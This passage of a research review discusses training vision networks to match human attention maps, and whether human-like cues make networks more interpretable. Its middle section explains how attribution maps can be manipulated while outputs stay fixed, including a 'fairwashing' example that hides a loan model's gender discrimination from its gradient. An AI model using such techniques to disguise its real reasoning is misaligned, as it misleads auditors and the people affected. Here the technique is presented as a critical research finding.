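|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's marks | 8 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Standardized | 0.20 | 1.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| Positive part | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's gradient | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Standardized | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.00 | 1.67 |
| Positive part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |

The distance between the two positive parts is about 2.2. Training can reduce it by raising the gradient on the muzzle and lowering it on the lawn. The lawn stops adding to the distance once its gradient falls below the map's average, even if it is still above zero, so a harmonized network can still make some use of the background.

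Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on ImageNet, using the first term only for photographs with a ClickMe map. On new photographs, a vision transformer's match with the human maps rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent of the ceiling, or from a correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48. Its top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its first choice is right, improved by 4 percent. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0's match with the human maps improved greatly, but its accuracy improved only slightly.

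Some of the transformer's gain in accuracy may come from the training recipe. Fel and colleagues checked that the recipe gave normal accuracy without the human maps, but they describe this check only for VGG16 and ResNet-50. Still, none of the four networks lost accuracy, so these architectures can have human-like maps without becoming less accurate. The researchers did not harmonize very large models such as CLIP, which would be expensive and might require more human maps.

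### Changing a map without changing the answers

The harmonizer trains a network's gradient map to resemble people's marks, and the ClickMe score measures how closely the same kind of map resembles them. A high score does not guarantee that training has changed how the network produces its answers, because a map can change while the answers stay almost the same.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, did this by altering the photograph. They searched for a small change $\delta$ that would turn the importance map $h$ into a chosen target $h^t$ but keep the network's outputs $g$ the same, by minimizing

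$$\lVert h(x+\delta)-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert^2$$

For example, they altered a photograph of a dog to give it the importance map of a cat. The alteration was barely visible, and the network's outputs typically changed by about a thousandth. The method worked on six kinds of attribution map, including integrated gradients. Smoothing, for instance with SmoothGrad, largely restored the original maps.

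The harmonizer changes the network instead of the photograph, and Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, showed that this can have the same effect. In one of their examples, a bank scores loan applicants mainly by gender:

$$\text{score} = 0.9\times\text{gender} + 0.1\times\text{income}$$

The gradient reveals the discrimination, because 0.9 is much larger than 0.1. Now suppose that everyone pays 40 percent of their income in tax. The bank can add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax), which is zero for every applicant:

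$$\text{score} = 0.9\times\text{gender} + 400.1\times\text{income} - 1000\times\text{tax}$$

All applicants get the same score as before, but gender now looks negligible.

This works because income and tax always change together, so the applicants' scores do not determine how a score would change if only income or only tax changed. Photographs constrain a classifier's gradients even less, because most changes to their pixels produce something no camera would record. Suppose real images vary in $d$ independent directions out of $D$. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists that gives the same outputs on all real images but has a gradient map close to the target. With suitable scaling, the mean squared error between the two maps is at most $d/D$. For example, with 150,528 pixel values and 1,000 directions, this bound is less than 0.01.

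To find such classifiers in practice, they trained networks with a loss that holds the outputs fixed and moves the map toward the target. The harmonizer moves the map in much the same way but lets the outputs change. A harmonized network could therefore come to rely on the muzzle, or it could keep relying on the lawn and change mainly its gradient.

Networks can also produce more human-like maps without human data. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes networks whose output can never change by more than the image does, and links this robustness to explanations that agree better with human reasoning.

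### Tests of harmonized networks that do not score the map

The animal-detection test with partly revealed photographs uses only a network's answers, so a change confined to the gradient on ordinary photographs would not be enough to improve the result. In harmonized networks, especially the transformer, accuracy depended on the visible pixels in a more humanlike way, although the loss had no term rewarding this. The test is still related to the training, because Clicktionary players' marks determined which pixels to reveal. A network that relies on the kind of region players mark should do well when it sees mainly such regions. If that explains the result, the harmonizer changed what the network relies on, and not just its map.

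In *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), Linsley, Feng and colleagues looked for the smallest change to each of 1,000 photographs that made a network change its answer. They measured the size of the change and how well its location matched the human ClickMe map. Across 283 networks, the more accurate ones took larger changes to fool (correlation 0.70), but those changes matched the ClickMe maps less well (−0.53).

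Harmonized networks avoided this trade-off. A harmonized ResNet-50 tolerated an average change of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, and was 14 percent more accurate. The changes that fooled harmonized networks also matched the human maps better than those for any other network. In a photograph of a monkey, for example, the change distorted the face and left the rest of the image unchanged.

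The better match with human maps adds little evidence, because the search for these changes follows the network's gradient, which the harmonizer trains. The size of the change is more independent of that training because it depends on when the answer flips, but it measures robustness and does not identify the cues behind the answer.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) ran the most independent test so far in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*. Two monkeys each saw 14 photographs while electrodes recorded from their inferotemporal cortex. The researchers showed each photograph in 256 positions to one monkey and 49 to the other, to map how strongly each part of it activated the neurons. They fitted a linear model to predict the neurons' activity from a network's responses and tested it on a photograph left out of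 the fitting.

Among 135 networks, higher accuracy again went with worse predictions of neural activity, and neither adversarial training nor training without labels solved the problem. Six harmonized networks predicted this activity better than the best of the others in all three sets of recordings. The prediction score used neither gradients nor human marks, so this is good evidence that harmonizing changes what a network represents.

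But the neurons were in areas that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe players nearly always mark an animal's face. Harmonizing may have helped mainly by making networks emphasize faces, or by making them ignore the background. Training with outlines of whole objects instead of human marks would help distinguish between these explanations. The recordings also covered only 28 photographs, and the group that developed the harmonizer ran all these tests.

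### Human marks for detecting synthetic faces

Another group had already added human maps to the loss for a different task. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of real people from synthetic faces. They showed 363 people pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, asked which was which, and had them mark the regions that supported their choice. Marks from correct answers gave human maps for 1,821 faces. The loss for each face is

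$$0.5\,\lVert s_{\text{human}}-s_{\text{model}}\rVert^2 - 0.5\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The network's map $s_{\text{model}}$ comes from class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Computing it requires no gradient, which makes training cheaper.

Boyd and colleagues tested the networks on 600,000 faces from six image generators. The table shows the area under the curve for DenseNet121, averaged over ten training runs. The last column is for ordinary training on seven times as many images.

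| Generator | Ordinary training | With human maps | Seven times the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 0.580 | 0.702 | 0.601 |
| StyleGAN | 0.563 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.529 | 0.704 | 0.716 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.528 | 0.705 | 0.714 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.489 | 0.614 | 0.581 |
| StarGANv2 | 0.403 | 0.513 | 0.358 |

The researchers describe all six generators as new to the networks, but about half of the synthetic training faces came from StyleGAN2. Human maps worked better than more training images for four of the generators, but slightly worse for StyleGAN2 and its variant StyleGAN2-ADA. This suggests that human maps help most when the test images differ from the training images. But the score for StarGANv2 was hardly better than guessing, and one of the other architectures did slightly worse on ProGAN with human maps than without them.

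It is less clear whether people's marks contained the useful information. People did no better than chance in an earlier version of the experiment without marking, but were right 69 percent of the time with marking. If they either recognized the synthetic face or guessed, about 45 percent of their correct answers were lucky guesses, and the marks they made for those answers may have been worthless.

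The human maps could have helped partly by keeping the network from relying on the background. To test this, Boyd and colleagues replaced the human maps with masks from a program that outlines facial regions. The masks improved performance, but less than the human maps did. Since all the faces were aligned the same way, a stricter control would give every face the same average human map. If that worked as well as the individual maps, the marks on individual faces would not matter.

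### Better maps without better generalization

If networks generalize better because their maps are more human-like, the networks whose maps improve most should also generalize best. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using masks that marked the relevant part of each image.

In an artificial task, a network had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two. A small box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the correct answer during training, but indicated the wrong answer in the test. An ordinary network relied on the box, so its test predictions were reversed, with an area under the curve of 0. Penalizing the gradient outside the mask prevented this, although training was unstable. Across training methods, better maps were associated with better results.

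One network did not fit this pattern. It had trained on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, so it could not learn the shortcut. It generalized well, but its maps still highlighted the box. The pattern also failed to hold on medical images, where the relationship between disease and the hospital or camera view changed between training and testing. Training with masks improved generalization, but networks with better maps did not reliably generalize better.

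One method that Viviano and colleagues tested does not use attribution maps. It penalizes the difference between a network's internal response to an image and its response to the same image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. A network cannot satisfy this penalty by adjusting its gradient alone, because its response has to stay the same when the background changes. Using this method with ClickMe maps would avoid much of the objection to the harmonizer.

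### Training attention on where people look

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, tried a related approach, adjusting only the attention weights of a vision transformer using SALICON's maps of where people look. Knights also trained a control network on the same maps, each paired with the wrong photograph, so it could learn what the maps have in common, such as a bright center, but not where people look in a particular image.

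The trained network's attention rollout matched the human maps better than the control's on all five measures. Training also shifted the network's attention slightly toward some human preferences. People's attention was 0.030 higher on small objects than on large ones. The original network's attention was 0.007 higher on large objects, while the trained network's was 0.009 higher on small ones. The network's attention also became more concentrated, but this closed only about a tenth of the gap with people.

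Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, distorted ones and a set of unfamiliar images. Knights interprets this as human-like attention gained without losing accuracy. But we would also expect accuracy to stay the same if training had changed the map and not the cues the network uses to answer. This is a particular concern because rollout served as the network's map in both training and scoring. A deletion test based on the human maps would help distinguish these possibilities.

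The equivalent procedure, with Grad-CAM in place of rollout, failed on a ResNet-50. The correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. Knights suggests that transformers are better suited to such training because their attention is separate from the parts that store what the network has learned. However, Fel and colleagues had harmonized a ResNet-50 and improved both its map and its accuracy, so the failure probably comes from this procedure rather than from convolution.

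### Changing what the network sees

In their 2025 review, Linsley and colleagues argue that larger collections of human maps will not be enough, and that networks should learn from data more like those that shape biological vision. Lu and colleagues moved toward this without using human maps. Their "developmental visual diet" imitates how vision improves from birth, when the world looks blurred and low in contrast with little color, to age 25. Each pass through the training images represents a fixed number of months. Three filters, which blur the images and reduce their contrast and color, weaken as the simulated age increases.

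The first filter blurs the image. For an image $w$ pixels wide and a visual acuity of $x$, the width of the blur is $\sigma = w/(750x)$. In a 224-pixel image, this is about 9 pixels for 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels for normal adult vision. The second filter splits the image into spatial frequencies and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

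Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest frequency, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age $t$ in months on a scale from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the threshold falls. The third filter mixes the color image with a gray version of it, using less gray as the simulated child grows older.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 34 percent and an accuracy of 63.0 percent. One version of the diet raised shape bias to 70 percent and accuracy to 65.0 percent. A second raised shape bias to 83 percent but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and a third reached a shape bias of 90 percent, within the human range. The diet also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

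Of the three filters, contrast had the largest effect on shape bias. In networks trained on a smaller set of photographs, the contrast filter alone produced a shape bias of 73 percent, compared with 41 percent for blur alone and 85 percent for all three filters together. The contrast filter deletes weak frequencies, which removes faint surface detail but keeps much of an object's overall structure. Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the order of the simulated ages.

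The loss used no human answers, but Lu and colleagues chose the diet's settings partly by their effect on shape bias, so other tests are more independent. In the scenes that form hidden shapes, a ResNet-50 trained with the diet found 36 percent of the shapes, compared with 9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The diet about doubled accuracy under severe noise, blur and bad weather, and raised it from 11 to 39 percent under one strong adversarial attack. The improvement on blurred images is unsurprising because the network had trained on them, but it had not trained on snow or adversarial changes.

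The networks became strongly shape-biased at a simulated age of about 20 months, and children show a shape bias by age two. This similarity is weak evidence that the two develop alike, because the researchers chose how many months each training pass represented.

Comparing diet-trained networks with ClickMe maps would avoid the harmonizer's circularity, because these networks never trained on human marks. Testing harmonized networks on the hidden shapes would show whether learning where people find the important features also teaches a network to combine them into a whole.

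## Whether human-like cues make a network easier to interpret

Networks that use human-like cues are appealing partly because they might be easier to understand. If a network recognizes dogs by the muzzle, as people do, we might expect to find an internal "muzzle" feature whose responses we can predict. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) describe a version of this argument, in which networks whose decisions resemble people's may rely on human-like features, which would make them more interpretable.

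The argument holds only if four things are true. The map that shows the network relying on the muzzle must be correct. The network must represent the same property of the muzzle that people use, not just depend on the same pixels. Each of its features must correspond to one such property, not a mixture of several. And people who can name the features must be able to predict what the network will do with a new photograph.

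### Plausible maps and faithful maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is whether it convinces people, from its faithfulness, which is whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. If a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a mapping method that outlines the animal in any photograph would produce a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The map would highlight the wolf's face, as we would expect, although the network ignores it.

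An unfaithful explanation can be useful. In a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighted words have nothing to do with the model's answer, but users find them more convincing than punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

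Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgments of an explanation should play no part in testing whether it is faithful. By this standard, a ClickMe score measures the plausibility of a network's gradient map rather than its faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But in the example of the stars and moons, the shape rule and the location rule gave the same answers on every training picture. A method that marked the shape for the first rule and the corner for the second would fail such a test, even though both maps were right.

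### When a difference comes from the test

A network can also seem to use stranger cues than it does. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does in a particular situation. Infants seem to know that objects fall, since they stare longer at an object in a puppet show when it floats without support. They seem to drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity.

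Fairer tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for human speech, so researchers raised one with sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving networks human limits, giving people the limits of machines, or adapting the task to each. For example, networks often have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually answer more freely. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Hu and Frank, who showed that the extra demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

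Researchers should therefore check that a network's unfamiliar cue is not a product of the test before looking for new concepts to describe it. For instance, the ordinary ResNet-50 may have failed to recognize actions from bodies on a black background partly because the format was unfamiliar.

### Similar judgments from different dimensions

Even a fair comparison of answers may not reveal what the internal features mean. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compares people and networks using an odd-one-out task, in which an observer sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. It uses 4.7 million human choices among images of 1,854 objects.

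For the main network, VGG-16, they simulated 20 million choices. If $z_i$ is the list of responses to image $i$ in the layer just before the output, the similarity of two images is the dot product

$$S_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$$

The two most similar images form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. The researchers then described each object with a small set of dimensions that predicted the choices. An object's values on these dimensions could not be negative, and most were close to zero. The researchers obtained 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

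Twelve people labeled the network's dimensions from the images that scored highest on them. Many dimensions seemed easy to name, with labels such as "food-related", "round" or "green". Three further checks supported the labels: Grad-CAM maps highlighted sensible regions, images generated to score highly on a dimension showed the named property, and changes to color, shape or background mostly had the expected effects.

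When Mahner and colleagues compared matching dimensions directly, they found that the network's "animal" dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. A dimension for string-like objects also included things that were not string-like. The invented values below show how such a mixture could go unnoticed.

| Object | People, "animal" | People, "metal" | Network, "animal" | Network, "metal" |
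|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hamster | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cage | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Teapot | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Given the cat, the hamster and the cage, both people and the network pick the cage as the odd one out, because the cat and the hamster have a similarity of 9, more than any other pair. The network's highest-scoring objects on its "animal" dimension are also real animals, so the name looks right. But given the cat, the cage and the teapot, people pick the cat, while the network picks the teapot because its similarity is 6 between the cat and the cage and 4 between the cage and the teapot.

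In the real data, the best-matching pair of human and network dimensions correlated at 0.80, and the overall patterns of similarity at 0.55. People's dimensions mostly concerned what objects are, while more of the network's concerned how they look. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did, though the difference was smaller for CLIP. The task could explain part of this difference, since people can use everything they know about a teapot to judge what it resembles. The network didn't do the task, and the researchers instead calculated its choices from dot products.

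There is also a mathematical reason why similarity judgments cannot reveal what individual units mean. Suppose one network has a unit $a$ for "animal" and a unit $m$ for "metal". Another has the units $(a+m)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-m)/\sqrt2$ instead. For any two objects, the second network's similarity is

$$\frac{(a_1+m_1)(a_2+m_2)}{2}+\frac{(a_1-m_1)(a_2-m_2)}{2} = a_1a_2+m_1m_2$$

This equals the first network's similarity, so both networks always make the same choice, but neither of the second network's units stands for "animal" or "metal". Mahner and colleagues allowed no negative values in the dimensions they derived, which rules out this particular mixture in those dimensions but does not make the network's own units any easier to name.

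An earlier comparison, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), found that a linear transformation learned from one set of human judgments also brought networks closer to human judgments in two other sets. The networks therefore seem to contain much of the information behind human similarity judgments, but to weight or combine it differently.

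### Image regions behind human-like similarity

Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, looked for the image regions that make a network's similarity judgments resemble people's. They used sets of 120 images, such as animals or vehicles, for which people had rated the similarity of every pair. For one image, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the network's and people's similarities to the other 119. The researchers removed one of VGG-16's 512 feature maps from the processing of that image and calculated the correlation again. The importance of feature map $k$ is the drop:

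$$\text{importance}_k = \rho - \rho_{\text{without }k}$$

The heatmap of an image is an average of the feature maps, weighted by importance, with negative values set to zero. For a truck with a colorful picture of peppers on its side, a model that predicts human gaze marked the peppers, while the heatmap marked the wheels. Marking the wheels makes sense because the lower part of a vehicle helps distinguish trucks from trains and motorcycles.

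Keeping only feature maps with high importance improved predictions of human judgments that the researchers had not used to select the maps. Predictions improved for all six image categories and for networks trained on either ImageNet or ecoset. But the two networks' heatmaps sometimes disagreed. The median correlation between them was 0.80 for animals and 0.56 for vegetables, and outside the animal category about a tenth of images had correlations below 0.2.

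Removing one feature map at a time has the same weakness as occlusion, because if two feature maps both respond to wheels, both may seem unimportant. The heatmaps also show which parts of the network's response help it match people's ratings, not which parts of the image people looked at or considered. Covering the wheels and asking people to rate the trucks again would directly test whether people considered the wheels.

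### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Zimmermann and colleagues measured interpretability by asking people to predict the responses of single units. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new images would activate it more. They tested 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed quality checks.

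With natural photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, a much older network. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy or more human-like decisions did not tend to have more interpretable units. This is evidence against the argument Zimmermann and colleagues set out to test, although a comparison of nine networks could detect only a fairly strong relationship.

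The 80 percent accuracy also overstates how well people understood the units. The new images were the ones in ImageNet that activated a unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, accuracy fell sharply. A name based on the images that activate a unit most may therefore be a poor guide to how the unit usually responds, as with the "animal" dimension that also responded to cages.

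Another problem with this test is that people can score above chance by ruling out the image that looks like the least activating examples. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer.

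In the original test, the ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the transformer 80 percent. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the transformer is more interpretable. But the difference nearly disappears if we instead divide each gain by the largest gain possible above the baseline, which gives the ResNet-50 0.23/0.40 = 0.58 and the transformer 0.264/0.464 = 0.57. The baselines show that small differences in this test are unreliable, but they don't establish which network is easier to interpret.

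### Human alignment and sparse features

Single units may also be the wrong thing to test, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers increasingly use a sparse autoencoder to separate them. This is a small additional network that approximates the responses $e$ to an image patch as a sum of directions $d_k$, plus a constant $b$:

$$e \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Each direction is a feature, and $z_k$ is how strongly the patch activates it. There are many more features than units, but only a few are active at a time. Colin and colleagues used 7,680 features for most of their networks and allowed at most 38 to be active on each patch.

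The researchers tested six vision transformers, two trained with labels and four trained on unlabeled images or on images with text. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, with heatmaps, and one synthetic image. In one task, they clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new photograph. In another, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

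| Network | Score for clicks | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels, small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Trained with labels, standard | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for both clicks and agreement, so people can feel that they understand a feature when they do not.

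The overlap between the regions important to each network and those important to people had little relation to interpretability, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.30 depending on the measure. A network's agreement with people's broad similarity judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, correlated with its interpretability at about 0.85. Agreement on finer distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, did not significantly predict interpretability.

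With six networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a moderate benefit from using the same regions as people could easily go undetected. Training on human labels may also explain part of the link with broad categories. The two most interpretable networks were trained this way, which could make their features both easier to name and more similar to human categories.

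The best predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature responds to a small part of an image, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. The scoring of clicks does not explain this. If $p$ is the share of pixels that respond less than the clicked one, and $q$ is the share that respond less than the average, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2q} & \text{if } p<q \\[2mm] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-q}{2(1-q)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

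Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but a random click has an expected score of $0.75-0.5q$, where $q$ is the fraction of pixels below the average. The expected score is 0.30 for a local feature with 90 percent of pixels below the average and 0.45 for a feature with 60 percent. The formula therefore makes it harder to score well on local features, yet networks with more local features still scored higher.

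Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how localized a unit's response was and how well people could predict it. They compared single units instead of sparse features, and used a test that people could partly solve by elimination. Training the same network with and without pressure toward local features would be a more direct test than comparing six networks that differ in many ways.

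Tests with people are expensive, so researchers often use automatic scores. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts one from language research. A program captions each part of an image, and a language model uses the captions to guess what activates a feature. A language model then uses this guess to predict the feature's responses to other images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real responses. Chiaburu and colleagues checked this score in a user study. They also found that the standard scores for sparse features did not correlate with this score or with one another. A claim that one network has more interpretable features than another may therefore depend on which score the researchers chose.

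### Can people predict the network's answers?

Naming features is most useful if it helps people predict what a network will do. In an earlier study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether attribution maps help people do this. Participants saw photographs with the network's answers, and most groups also saw maps. They then predicted the network's answers to new photographs, this time without maps. Everyone did this three times, with five training and seven test photographs each time.

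One network told huskies from wolves by the background. Another had to tell two families of leaves apart by details such as veins and edges, because their shapes are too similar. The third, a ResNet-50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the average share of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly. One group saw maps of eye-catching regions unrelated to the network.

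| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

People can learn to predict a network that does not use human cues. Compared with training without maps, training with maps improved participants' predictions most for the network that used the background, even though people would look at the animal. Once participants had seen that the snow mattered, they could apply the rule themselves.

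None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows where the important features are without identifying them. If the maps highlight the ears of both kinds of fox, a participant still does not know whether the network uses the ears' size, shape or color. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike. So a network could use exactly the parts of an animal that people use and still be hard to predict.

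More faithful maps, as measured by deletion, were not more useful to participants. Faithfulness is still important, because people can learn the wrong rule from an unfaithful map. But a faithful map may be too complicated to learn from, or may leave out the property that matters.

### Should networks be limited to cues people know?

There is still a practical case for human-like cues. People know a lot about when their own cues fail. If a network recognizes dogs by the muzzle, we can expect trouble when a dog faces away from the camera, without testing thousands of photographs. A doctor can also check a familiar sign of disease on an X-ray more easily than a pattern that no doctor has learned to see. Colin and colleagues propose in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that training for local features and human-like broad categories could make networks easier to interpret.

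However, a cue can be familiar to people and still be a poor basis for a network's decision. For example, the network that used side markers on X-rays was relying on a shortcut. Researchers' familiarity with the markers helped them notice the mistake, but it did not make the network's diagnosis more reliable.

An unfamiliar cue can also be valid. The leaf experiment is the clearest example. Its participants were recruited online and unlikely to be botanists, but after only a few examples with maps they learned to predict a classifier that relied on details they would not normally use. But nobody has shown that people could learn to use the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

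Colin and colleagues suggest that the newer networks in their 2026 study may have "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. The low interpretability scores do not establish this, because the sparse autoencoder could have mixed several ordinary features together, or a feature could combine an object with its usual surroundings. To show that a feature is both new and useful, researchers would have to remove it and find that the network does worse, including on images from sources outside its training data.

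Treating people as the standard can hide such features. Funke and colleagues warn that a human point of view can distort how researchers interpret machines. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other minds against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. Some interpretability scores also depend on human categories. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches sparse features to attributes that people have labeled in images, and allows several features to stand for one attribute. This is a good test of whether a network has familiar concepts, but a consistent feature that nobody has named yet would score badly.

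A better test for unfamiliar features would let people learn them first. Researchers could show participants examples of a feature at many levels of activation, give feedback on their guesses, and then measure how well they predict its responses to ordinary new images. If participants improve with practice, people only lacked a name for the feature. A feature they still can't predict after many examples may be too complex to understand as a single concept, or may be several features that the method failed to separate.
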